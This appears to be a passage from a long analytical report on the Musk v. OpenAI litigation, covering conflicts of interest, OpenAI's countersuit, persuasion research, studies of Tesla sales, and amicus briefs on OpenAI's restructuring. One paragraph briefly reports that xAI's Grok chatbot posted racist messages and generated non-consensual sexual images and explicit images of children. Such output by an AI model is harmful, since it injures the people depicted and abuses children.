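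xAI also sued OpenAI over trade secrets. *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal the secrets. Musk is also suing OpenAI and Apple in Texas. In *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) described him as "hardly a stranger to using the legal system to benefit his AI ambitions". They added that he seemed to be the only private litigant broadly challenging the alliances among big technology companies. Federal antitrust enforcers have also examined those alliances, so the public can have reason to care about the question he raises even if he is acting in his own interest.

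On 30 April 2026, a lawyer on Savitt's side asked Musk whether xAI had used distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) to build Grok from OpenAI's models. Musk called it a general practice among AI companies. Pressed on whether that meant yes, he answered "Partly", and added that companies routinely used other people's models to validate their own. The answer was embarrassing because he was accusing OpenAI of misusing his contributions while his own company was profiting from OpenAI's work. As evidence of why he sued, it adds little to his ownership of xAI.

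### What became of the countersuit

OpenAI used this history both to discredit Musk as a witness and to support a countersuit. It accused him of unlawfully harming its business through press attacks, social media posts, legal claims and his bid for OpenAI, and asked for damages and a court order to make him stop.

On 12 August 2025 the judge refused Musk's request to dismiss the countersuit, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that she permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims in the same order, two of them for racketeering. A jury was then due to hear both sides' claims in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

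The trial that began in April covered only Musk's claims as a donor, so the verdict did not settle OpenAI's own claims. It is unclear whether OpenAI is still pursuing them. The August ruling meant that OpenAI's allegations could amount to a legal wrong if true, but it did not establish that they were true. OpenAI has continued to accuse Musk of harassment, but the trial did not resolve that charge or his charge that OpenAI betrayed its mission.

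### How careful is xAI?

The defendants could also have asked why Musk was not running a more careful company if he was so worried about AI. Savitt touched on this when he suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist content. Musk replied that reading something racist does not make you racist. Axios pointed out that nobody in the first week had mentioned Grok's worst behavior, which included posting racist messages, creating sexual images of adults without their consent and generating explicit images of children. It suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft, which both offer chatbots, might be saving the subject for later or avoiding it because the law on chatbots is so unclear.

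xAI has also been slower than its competitors to publish safety information. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission, and xAI published a short report that August. The critics worked for xAI's competitors, as Musk competes with OpenAI, but anyone could check whether they were right by looking for the report.

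Musk had also testified that a company seeking profit cannot be safe. By that standard, xAI could not be safe either, no matter how many reports it published.

xAI's record has no bearing on whether OpenAI misused Musk's gifts. It does matter to anyone who was hoping for a Musk victory on safety grounds. If the court had removed OpenAI's leaders and taken billions of dollars from the company, some of its customers would probably have moved to competitors, and one of those competitors is xAI.

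### What Musk said in reply

Self-interest does not easily explain what Musk did before 2023. In January 2015, eight years before he had an AI company to promote, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. He testified that he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about the danger, that his brother had called the subject a "buzzkill", and that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. This was a fair question about Musk's reliability, but his early concern does not depend on the answer, since neither side disputed that the founders wanted safety to be a priority.

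Musk also told jurors several times that he could have made OpenAI a for-profit company, like his others. "I deliberately chose this," he said, "for the public good." The emails about control suggest that this account is too simple. But he put about $38 million into a nonprofit that gave him no shares, and OpenAI acknowledged that he later declined equity in its for-profit arm. He would probably have accepted the equity if he had only wanted to make money from OpenAI.

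Musk's last reply was to give up any claim to the money. At a hearing on 13 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers had said Musk was asking for billions of dollars to compete with OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). That was a reasonable reading of his case at the time, since his damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, had credited Musk's contributions with 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value and estimated that he might be owed between $79 billion and $134 billion. The companies' lawyers said such an award would transfer billions from a nonprofit to a "donor-turned competitor", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026).

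Musk changed his request within a month of the judge's remark. His lawyers told the court that he "irrevocably commits" to having any award go to OpenAI's charity, if the law allowed it, and would seek nothing for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) described the filing as a response to the judge's concern. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused him of trying to "recast his public narrative about his lawsuit".

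OpenAI was probably right that Musk was thinking about appearances, but a written commitment to a court is hard to take back whatever prompted it. A more serious limitation is that the pledge applied only to the "claims set for trial" and not to the antitrust claims in the second phase, where xAI is a plaintiff and could still seek money for itself.

### Where motive matters

Musk's motives mattered especially because nobody else could confirm much of what his case relied on. Jurors had to consider what he had told the other founders about his donations and when he began to suspect that they had broken their word. Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), which quoted her, reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no "smoking-gun document".

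The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* singled out Brockman's private notes from November 2017 as the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. Musk's ownership of xAI gives no reason to doubt them, because Brockman wrote them more than five years before xAI existed and did not write them to help Musk. Their meaning also doesn't depend on who brought the case. Likewise, OpenAI had a commercial reason to quote the emails that hurt Musk, including his demand for "initial control", but that is no reason to doubt that he wrote them.

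Documents need interpretation, though, and each side picks the ones that suit it. Brockman's notes are good evidence that he had doubts about committing to a nonprofit, but they don't show whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts. On that question, jurors needed testimony from people with a great deal at stake. A trial offers some protection against selective quotation, because the other side can produce the emails left out.

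The argument from motive applies equally to OpenAI's witnesses. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and losing the case could have derailed that plan. According to The Next Web, Altman acknowledged having "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses described him as dishonest. Musk missed closing arguments on 14 May to travel to Beijing with President Trump's delegation, and OpenAI's lawyers emphasized his absence. Someone who distrusts both men can still rely on the documents, and on former employees and directors who did not own a competing company.

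The defendants separately argued that Musk had behaved the same way. Under the doctrine of unclean hands, courts sometimes refuse to help a plaintiff who has acted wrongly in the matter he is suing over. Musk's founding of xAI as a for-profit company in 2023 fits this doctrine poorly, because xAI had never promised to be a charity. His attempt to take control of OpenAI in 2017 fits better, since it involved the same organization and founders. Even so, if OpenAI had misused charitable money, the public would have an interest in getting it back regardless of Musk's behavior.

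Motive also matters to what a court should order. A plaintiff who wants to protect a charity and one who wants to weaken a competitor might prove the same breach but ask for different remedies. Gonzalez Rogers was going to decide the remedies herself, so she could have separated the two aims, for instance by returning money to the nonprofit while leaving Altman in his job.

The court took some precautions against a verdict based on what jurors thought of Musk. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) provided for an online questionnaire for prospective jurors that listed the people involved in the trial. Gonzalez Rogers planned to question the candidates herself and then give each side 15 to 20 minutes for follow-up. She allowed four peremptory challenges, which let lawyers reject a candidate without giving a reason. She also barred general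 references to anyone's wealth.

Jurors could still weigh Musk's honesty, which was part of their job. Their verdict depended on when he knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. A juror who thought he had sued to help xAI might have doubted his claim that he learned the truth only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But even a juror who fully believed him could have concluded that he should have known from the papers Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019.

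## What research shows about causes with self-interested advocates

The jurors had to decide how far to trust Musk because he was testifying about his own past. People who followed the case in the news had to decide instead what to make of a competitor's argument that OpenAI had betrayed its safety mission, which could leave them more worried about OpenAI, less worried, or no different.

Psychologists have studied how audiences respond to self-interested advocates since the 1950s. More recently, economists have estimated how Musk's politics affected sales of electric cars, another cause he is closely associated with. None of this research measured the effect of Musk v. OpenAI, and none of the experiments was about AI, so the research is useful mainly for judging which kinds of damage are plausible.

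### Speakers with something to gain

Most people cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they judge the person making it. If that person would make the claim whether or not it was true, people learn very little from hearing it.

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker. A speaker with a "knowledge bias" has a lopsided view of the facts, perhaps because of their background. A speaker with a "reporting bias" may know better but says what suits the occasion. In their experiment, people learned about a politician's background or audience and then read his speech on a dispute between business and environmental interests. The speech persuaded them more when he took the side they had not expected.

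Either bias could apply to Musk. He may sincerely overrate the danger of a company whose founders he fell out with in 2017, or he may say more than he believes because a weaker OpenAI would help xAI. Listeners have reason to discount his claims in both cases, but he would be dishonest only in the second. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook, which cites the 1978 work, gives the example of an expert witness paid by the lawyers in a case. Stuart Russell's fee could have made him somewhat less credible for the same reason.

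Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the opposite situation in 1966, with a criminal who gave his opinions on law enforcement. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, he was very persuasive when he argued, against his own interest, for stronger law enforcement. Aronson later wrote in his textbook *The Social Animal* that the criminal did as well as a respected official who made the same case. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, he persuaded nobody and moved opinion slightly the other way. Safety advocates might fear a similar backlash from Musk's lawsuit, though a slight shift in one 1966 experiment is weak evidence for it.

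Musk has sometimes argued against his own interest too. In August 2024, the month he filed the federal suit, he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, including xAI. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. If the 1966 result applies here, Musk's support for SB 1047 was better advocacy for AI safety than his lawsuit, which asked a court to restrain only his competitor.

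### When someone points out the conflict

OpenAI's lawyers kept reminding people of Musk's interest in xAI. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured how well this sort of accusation works, running the same experiment first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from an online panel.

Each participant read 12 scientific claims from named researchers, mixed with 12 others that disguised the study's purpose. Six of the claims stood alone and six came with a criticism. For instance, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his study had no control group, and others that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years. Participants rated the truth of each claim, not the researcher, on a six-point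 scale.

| Criticism | Average fall in belief, students | Average fall in belief, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 (*d* = 0.44) | 0.57 (*d* = 0.39) |
| The researcher had a conflict of interest | 0.59 (*d* = 0.41) | 0.83 (*d* = 0.58) |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (*d* = 0.51) | 0.67 (*d* = 0.50) |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (*d* = 0.58) | 0.93 (*d* = 0.65) |
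| The researcher's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 (*d* = 0.05) | 0.07 (*d* = 0.06) |
| Colleagues thought the researcher sloppy | 0.15 (*d* = 0.11) | 0.12 (*d* = 0.08) |

Each *d* value is the average fall in ratings divided by how much the ratings varied, and researchers usually call a value around 0.5 moderate. The differences among the first four rows were too small to be statistically reliable, so a conflict of interest lowered ratings about as much as a flaw in the research itself. That is a little alarming, because a missing control group weakens a result no matter who produced it, and a consulting fee is only a reason to check for such flaws. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. If jurors and newspaper readers behave like these participants, Savitt gained more by talking about xAI than by showing that Musk didn't know what a safety card was.

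People following Musk v. OpenAI may not behave like the participants in the Barnes study, though. Barnes and his colleagues chose obscure or invented claims so that nobody would already have an opinion, which left participants with little to go on except the researcher's word. Anyone following the case could have heard about the risks of AI from many other people. Barnes and his colleagues also cite an earlier study with a different result, in which the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding. That study surveyed scientists, who are better placed to judge methods.

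A conflict of interest could move the experiment's ratings from support to opposition without people adopting the opposite belief. One of the claims, presented alone, had an average rating of 3.03, where 1 meant strongly in favor and 6 strongly opposed. The average effect of a conflict of interest would move a claim like that to between 3.6 and 3.9, just past the midpoint. Hardly anyone would believe that foot powder prevents cancer unless a scientist had told them, and someone who stops trusting the scientist goes back to doubting the claim.

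How much the speaker matters also depends on how carefully people consider the message. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic afterward changed their minds more after reading six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Likability did matter to those who expected to discuss something else. The study did not test financial interest, but a similar pattern there would help safety advocates, because lawyers in an attorney general's office, who have to work through the arguments, would care less about Musk than people who only saw the headlines.

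Distrust can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from an untrustworthy source when they first read it, but over time they tended to separate the content from the source and their skepticism faded. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and later researchers have reproduced it only under certain conditions. It seems unlikely in Musk v. OpenAI, because Musk's name is in the case title and he has promised an appeal, so people will probably keep associating the arguments with him.

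### Musk's politics and electric cars

The market for electric cars offers some evidence, which laboratory experiments cannot, about whether people who turn against a famous advocate also give up on the cause. Tesla's customers were disproportionately Democrats, and many of them came to dislike Musk after he bought Twitter and allied himself with Donald Trump. If they lost interest in electric cars altogether, rather than switching to other brands, their dislike of Musk hurt the cause as well as him.

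Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared monthly new-car registrations from March 2020 to April 2025 in American counties with different shares of Democratic voters. They looked for a change after October 2022, when Musk completed the purchase of Twitter. Until then, a hypothetical all-Democratic county had been pulling ahead of an all-Republican one by about 0.15 Teslas per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. After that, its lead shrank by about 0.05 a month. The economists attributed this swing of roughly 0.2 a month to Musk. The same comparison for other electric cars and hybrids showed a swing of almost the same size in the other direction, so competitors gained about 98 sales for every 100 Tesla lost.

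Tesla's estimated total loss was about 1.02 million sales by this method and 1.26 million by a second one, or 67 to 83 percent of the number it sold. Competitors' sales of electric cars and hybrids were 17 to 22 percent higher as a result.

These effects are enormous, and industry analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were skeptical of them. Tesla's annual sales in the United States have never been much above 671,000, though Gillingham answered that the company could have built the extra cars. The estimates depend on what would have happened if Musk had stayed out of politics, which nobody can observe. The first method extends the earlier trend in a straight line for two and a half years. The second assumes that Democrats' and Republicans' preferences between Teslas and the alternatives would otherwise have changed in step.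 The finding that Musk drove away Democratic buyers is therefore more secure than the estimates of how many sales Tesla lost.

The figure of 98 in 100 is also less reassuring because it includes conventional hybrids, which run on gasoline. Gillingham and his co-authors repeated the analysis for California, counting only vehicles that could qualify for the state's zero-emission target. With less data for this part, they found practically no switching from Tesla to other qualifying cars, and concluded that California would have been on track for its 2026 target without Musk's effect. Still, a buyer who chooses a gasoline hybrid over a Tesla has not rejected cleaner cars altogether, only settled for one that does less for the cause.

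Musk's endorsement of the far-right German party Alternative für Deutschland in December 2024 is a more sharply defined event. Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert (2026), in *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour*, estimated that about 13,000 fewer Germans registered new Teslas in the first half of 2025 than would otherwise have done so, a drop of 63 percent. If all the lost buyers had chosen other electric cars, the true drop would be about half as large. But the economists found no measurable effect on other electric brands, so German buyers apparently did not turn against electric cars in general, and there is little sign that they switched from Tesla to its electric competitors.

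The best evidence of damage to the wider cause comes from five surveys by Alexandra Flores of Williams College and her colleagues, described in *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* (Petrova, 2025). The surveys ran between August 2023 and March 2025, each with roughly 500 to 700 American adults. In the last four, the researchers randomly assigned each person a question about buying either a "Tesla" or an "electric vehicle". Liberals grew less willing to buy a Tesla, especially if they had a low opinion of Musk. Their interest in electric cars in general also fell, but by less.

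Amanda Carrico, one of the researchers, said in CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025) that the loss of interest had started to "bleed over" to other electric cars. She wondered whether liberals were rejecting the technology or just disliked its leading brand and thought the alternatives were worse. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is So Unpopular* was less careful, saying that liberals were losing interest in all electric vehicles "thanks to Musk". The random assignment supports the comparison between Teslas and other electric cars, but it cannot explain why interest in all of them fell between surveys, when prices and much else were also changing. What people say they intend to buy is also an imperfect guide to what they do buy.

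Conservatives remained unlikely to buy an electric car of any brand, so they did not make up for the liberals Musk had lost. His move to the right did not make the cars less politically divisive, though Carrico had thought it might. She said that once people associate a product with a political identity, "it's very hard to undo that", a less hopeful view than the sleeper effect would suggest.

The car studies are only a loose guide to what happened to AI safety, because buyers were reacting to Musk's politics. They had always known that he made money from electric cars, and Democrats had bought more and more of them anyway, so an open commercial interest was evidently not enough to ruin the cause. Whether people can see an alternative probably matters more. A driver who dislikes Musk can buy a car from another company, and someone who dislikes Musk but worries about OpenAI can listen to its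 former employees. In California, at least, many people who gave up on Tesla seem not to have found an alternative that served the cause equally well.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists who study regulation have a less gloomy view of commercial allies. The best-known account is a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, which uses the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because legal shops had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. Yandle argued that rules often last when one group supplies a respectable reason for them and another has money at stake.

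On this view, a cause may need self-interested supporters. Musk could pay for years of litigation against OpenAI, which safety groups could not have afforded. But Yandle's bootleggers wisely kept quiet and let the Baptists make the moral argument. Musk was the plaintiff, the main donor and one of the first witnesses, so OpenAI could answer the moral argument by pointing to his self-interest.

A commercial ally can also change what a cause asks for. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how environmentalists and eastern U.S. producers of high-sulfur coal came to support the same pollution rules. The rules pushed new power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they could have burned cleaner coal from the West. The environmentalists got a law, but it protected eastern coal and cost more than necessary. A similar worry applies to Musk's proposed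 remedies, which would have removed OpenAI's leaders without requiring it to test its models more carefully.

People were applying Yandle's idea to AI before Musk sued. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and AI executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI companies, so he also had an interest in the outcome. AP reported that chatbot subscribers raised a similar suspicion in court in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

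### How far should a rival's lawsuit change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule can show how much a reasonable person should discount a speaker like Musk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI's restructuring reduces safety, and then learns that a critic has objected to it. How much they should change their estimate depends on how likely the critic would be to object if the restructuring reduced safety, compared with how likely the critic would be to object if it didn't.

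| What happens | Chance if the restructuring reduces safety | Chance if it does not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial rival sues | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 53% |
| A disinterested critic objects | 0.6 | 0.1 | about 86% |
| The rival loses because he sued too late | the same | the same | no change |

The rival would probably sue whether or not the claim is true, so his lawsuit is weak evidence for it. If the claim starts at even odds, and he sues with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false, his lawsuit raises its probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. The disinterested critic is less likely to speak up, but is six times as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. If the rival loses on timing, that doesn't change the claim's probability as long as such a loss is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. This assumption is reasonable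 if the deadline depends on what the rival knew and when.

The rival's motive doesn't take the figure below 50 percent. Only evidence that is more likely if the restructuring is harmless than if it reduces safety could do that, such as a thorough search that finds nothing. Suppose a rival with access to internal documents would have a 70 percent chance of finding evidence of reduced safety if there were any, and a 20 percent chance of finding something that looked like it if there were not. If he found nothing, the figure would drop from 53 percent to about 30 percent.

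Musk's trial was not that kind of search, because his claims did not concern how safely OpenAI builds its models. If the chance of such evidence coming out in court was more like 30 percent against 20 percent, its absence would bring belief back to almost exactly 50 percent. A listener could also reasonably become more skeptical if the rival's arguments were weaker than expected from someone with so much money and so much to gain. That skepticism would be based on the arguments themselves, so the listener would need to have followed them.

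The rival's lawsuit does not cancel out what other people say. Someone who heard from both the rival and the disinterested critic would be about 87 percent confident that the restructuring was harmful, provided the two had reached their views independently. But if people suspected the critic of working for the rival, they might put the chance of the critic objecting to a harmless restructuring at 40 percent instead of 10 percent. The critic's objection alone would then raise their belief from 50 percent to only 60 percent, not 86. On these numbers, safety advocates had little to lose from distrust of Musk, whose lawsuit was weak evidence to begin with, and much more to lose from distrust of the critics who took his side.

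## The safety groups and former employees who filed briefs

Encode, the safety group that OpenAI most openly suspected of working with Musk, supported only one of his four requests to the court. It is a youth-led nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and it co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Musk backed and OpenAI opposed. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15. Encode counted more than a thousand volunteers but had only three full-time employees when it filed its brief.

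Three other sets of outsiders also filed documents in Musk v. OpenAI between December 2024 and April 2025.

| Who filed | When | What they told the judge | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | 27 December 2024 | Stopping the restructuring would serve the public, because the restructuring would weaken safety | Accepted the brief |
| Delaware's attorney general | December 2024 | Her office would examine the restructuring; she backed neither side | Accepted the brief and let Musk answer it |
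| US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | 10 January 2025 | How to read antitrust law; they took no position on the outcome | Ruled without mentioning it |
| Twelve former OpenAI employees | 11 April 2025 | OpenAI had abandoned the mission that drew them there, and the nonprofit should keep control | Refused the brief |

When a judge accepts an amicus brief, it becomes part of the record, and she can consider it or ignore it.

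### What Encode argued

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists Musk's requests. He wanted to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investors who might back competitors such as xAI, to prevent overlaps between the two companies' boards, and to keep OpenAI from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest. He also wanted to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, which was the only request Encode supported. That was sensible, since an order about investors would have helped xAI without any obvious benefit to safety.

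A judge considering a preliminary injunction must ask whether it would serve the public interest, so Encode could raise the risks of AI. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) cited the statement on extinction risk that Altman had signed and a Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It added that people didn't have to believe in the extinction risk to want AI to be safe, because bias, disinformation and job losses were already problems.

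Encode's legal argument was more substantial. Under Delaware law, directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider shareholders, and by statute they owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. OpenAI planned to move control of its business from a charity's board to the board of a public benefit corporation.

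Encode gave two examples of what could be lost. One was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it. Encode asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally do that. The other came from an October 2022 text message in which Altman said the existing structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The nonprofit's board could not do that after giving up control.

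The practical loss may have been smaller than Encode suggested, since hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have enforced its promise or its directors' duty. But directors who are legally required to put safety first can at least cite that duty when they defend an expensive decision to investors.

Encode's last argument was that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset, and that the nonprofit should not sell it at any price. Its lawyers relied on OpenAI's own statements about its technology. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because money might not mean much after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If those statements are true, no buyer could offer enough. The argument is much weaker to a reader who thinks OpenAI exaggerates.

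Encode's argument was also awkward for Musk. He bid for the nonprofit's assets himself six weeks later, and by Encode's reasoning the board would have had to reject his bid too.

### Hinton, Russell and the headline

Encode (2024) announced the brief in a press release with statements from two computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, said OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to other developers. Stuart Russell said the nonprofit's board was giving up its ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing".

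Neither statement mentioned Musk, but Gizmodo's headline, *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, turned Hinton's objection to the restructuring into an endorsement of the whole case. The article itself was more carefully worded. Russell later testified for Musk as a paid expert, so "support" for the lawsuit describes his role better than Hinton's.

Musk's side agreed to let Encode file a brief. OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants with ties to Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, did not agree, and Law360's list of filings includes a formal opposition from Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief anyway, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

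It is hard to tell whether Encode's brief made any difference. When Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025, she agreed that the public would benefit from one if the restructuring put OpenAI's charitable work at risk. But she based this on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation and did not cite Encode. She also said this public benefit depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. Encode could not help with that question because it knew nothing about what Musk and the other founders had said to each other.

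### Why the judge refused the former employees

Most of the twelve former employees had worked in AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented them.

One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, added his own three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of making departing employees sign agreements never to criticize it. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too, and that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people without really limiting its own growth.

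Markov had moved to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI mentioned in its response that some of the former employees worked there. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. The experiments on self-interested speakers suggest that people ought to find him more convincing for that reason. Anthropic may also have given him shares, which would give him a financial interest in the other side, though he did not need to join Musk's case to benefit from them.

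Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief in a footnote to a later order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide. Since she had accepted Encode's brief a few months earlier, people who followed the case wondered why she treated the two differently.

Consent does not explain it. OpenAI and Microsoft had refused to consent to Encode's brief too.

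The contents of the two briefs explain part of it. The former employees described meetings, memos and promises. In an American court, facts like these normally come from witnesses, who testify under oath and answer questions from the other side. An amicus who puts them in a brief avoids those questions. The former employees also argued that the public was better off with a nonprofit in control. Encode had no inside knowledge, so its lawyers wrote mostly about the law and the public interest, though they also relied on facts such as opinion polls and Altman's text message.

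A better explanation is that the two briefs concerned different motions. Encode filed while Musk was asking for an injunction, when the judge had to look at evidence and weigh the public interest. The former employees filed more than five weeks after she had ruled on the injunction, when she was considering the motions to dismiss. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would add up to a legal claim, so further evidence that the plaintiff is right can't help her. She said the former employees' brief did not help with "the instant motions", which supports this reading.

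Judges in Gonzalez Rogers's district seem to welcome outside briefs when considering an injunction. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War, a different judge on the same court accepted all five briefs that outsiders had offered and let others file without asking permission (*Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, 2026). One case is limited evidence, but Encode's lawyers had also cited a 2020 case in which Gonzalez Rogers herself accepted outside briefs.

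The refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether the former employees were right or whether the judge believed them. If they had filed in January, she might well have accepted their brief.

### Delaware and the federal agencies

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a stronger legal position than any of the private filers because she could sue over OpenAI's charitable purpose herself. She supported neither Musk nor OpenAI, and told Gonzalez Rogers that her office would examine any restructuring to make sure it protected the public.

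Musk asked for permission to respond. According to Law360's *United States Weighs In As Musk Responds To Delaware's Interest* (2025), he welcomed Delaware's investigation but complained that it had come late and could not protect his own interests. He had some reason to be uneasy, because a judge who believes a public official is already looking after a charity sees less need for a donor to do the same.

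The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed by the Justice Department and the FTC, is even further from the subject of safety. It discusses only antitrust law, mainly the rule against one person serving on the boards of two competitors. Hoffman had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Templeton, a Microsoft employee, had been an observer on OpenAI's. OpenAI argued that nothing remained to decide because both had left. The agencies replied that a resignation does not by itself end such a claim, since the company could do the same thing again. They took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true or whether he should get his injunction.

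Few people treated this as neutral. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* explained that the agencies had taken no view of the facts, but its headline presented them as supporting Musk. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, called the document the "Statement of Interest Supporting Elon Musk". He was glad that the FTC was "defending the interests of an American citizen" after what he called a multi-year war against Musk.

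The agencies' argument did not help Musk. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that "there was no claim to moot," because the overlaps had stopped four months before Musk complained about them and he had therefore never had standing to bring the claim.

### Why California would not join Musk

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the power to authorize Musk to sue over the charity, and Musk asked him to use it. When Bonta did not answer, Musk named him as a defendant. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Bonta objected partly under the Eleventh Amendment, which restricts lawsuits against states in federal court.

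Bonta's office declined to join the case in a letter dated 14 April 2025, which Tong described for Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office said that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. He had tried to buy them two months earlier. Musk's lawyer responded that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

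Musk asked the California attorney general's office to reconsider its decision not to join the suit against OpenAI, and it refused in June. "There is no statutory basis for reconsideration," a supervising deputy attorney general wrote, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). She added that her office was replying only as a courtesy.

Both reasons in the April letter were about Musk, and neither was a defense of OpenAI's plan, which Bonta's office was still reviewing. Bonta's refusal is one of the best-documented ways Musk's commercial interests may have hurt his case before the trial, because a public official with undoubted authority to sue cited those interests as a reason for staying out. But Bonta might have refused anyway, since an attorney general who is already negotiating with a company has little to gain from handing the state's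 claim to someone else, especially someone as unpredictable as Musk.

### What OpenAI demanded from Encode

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy knocked on Nathan Calvin's door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, and delivered a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed. He described the visit publicly that October, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

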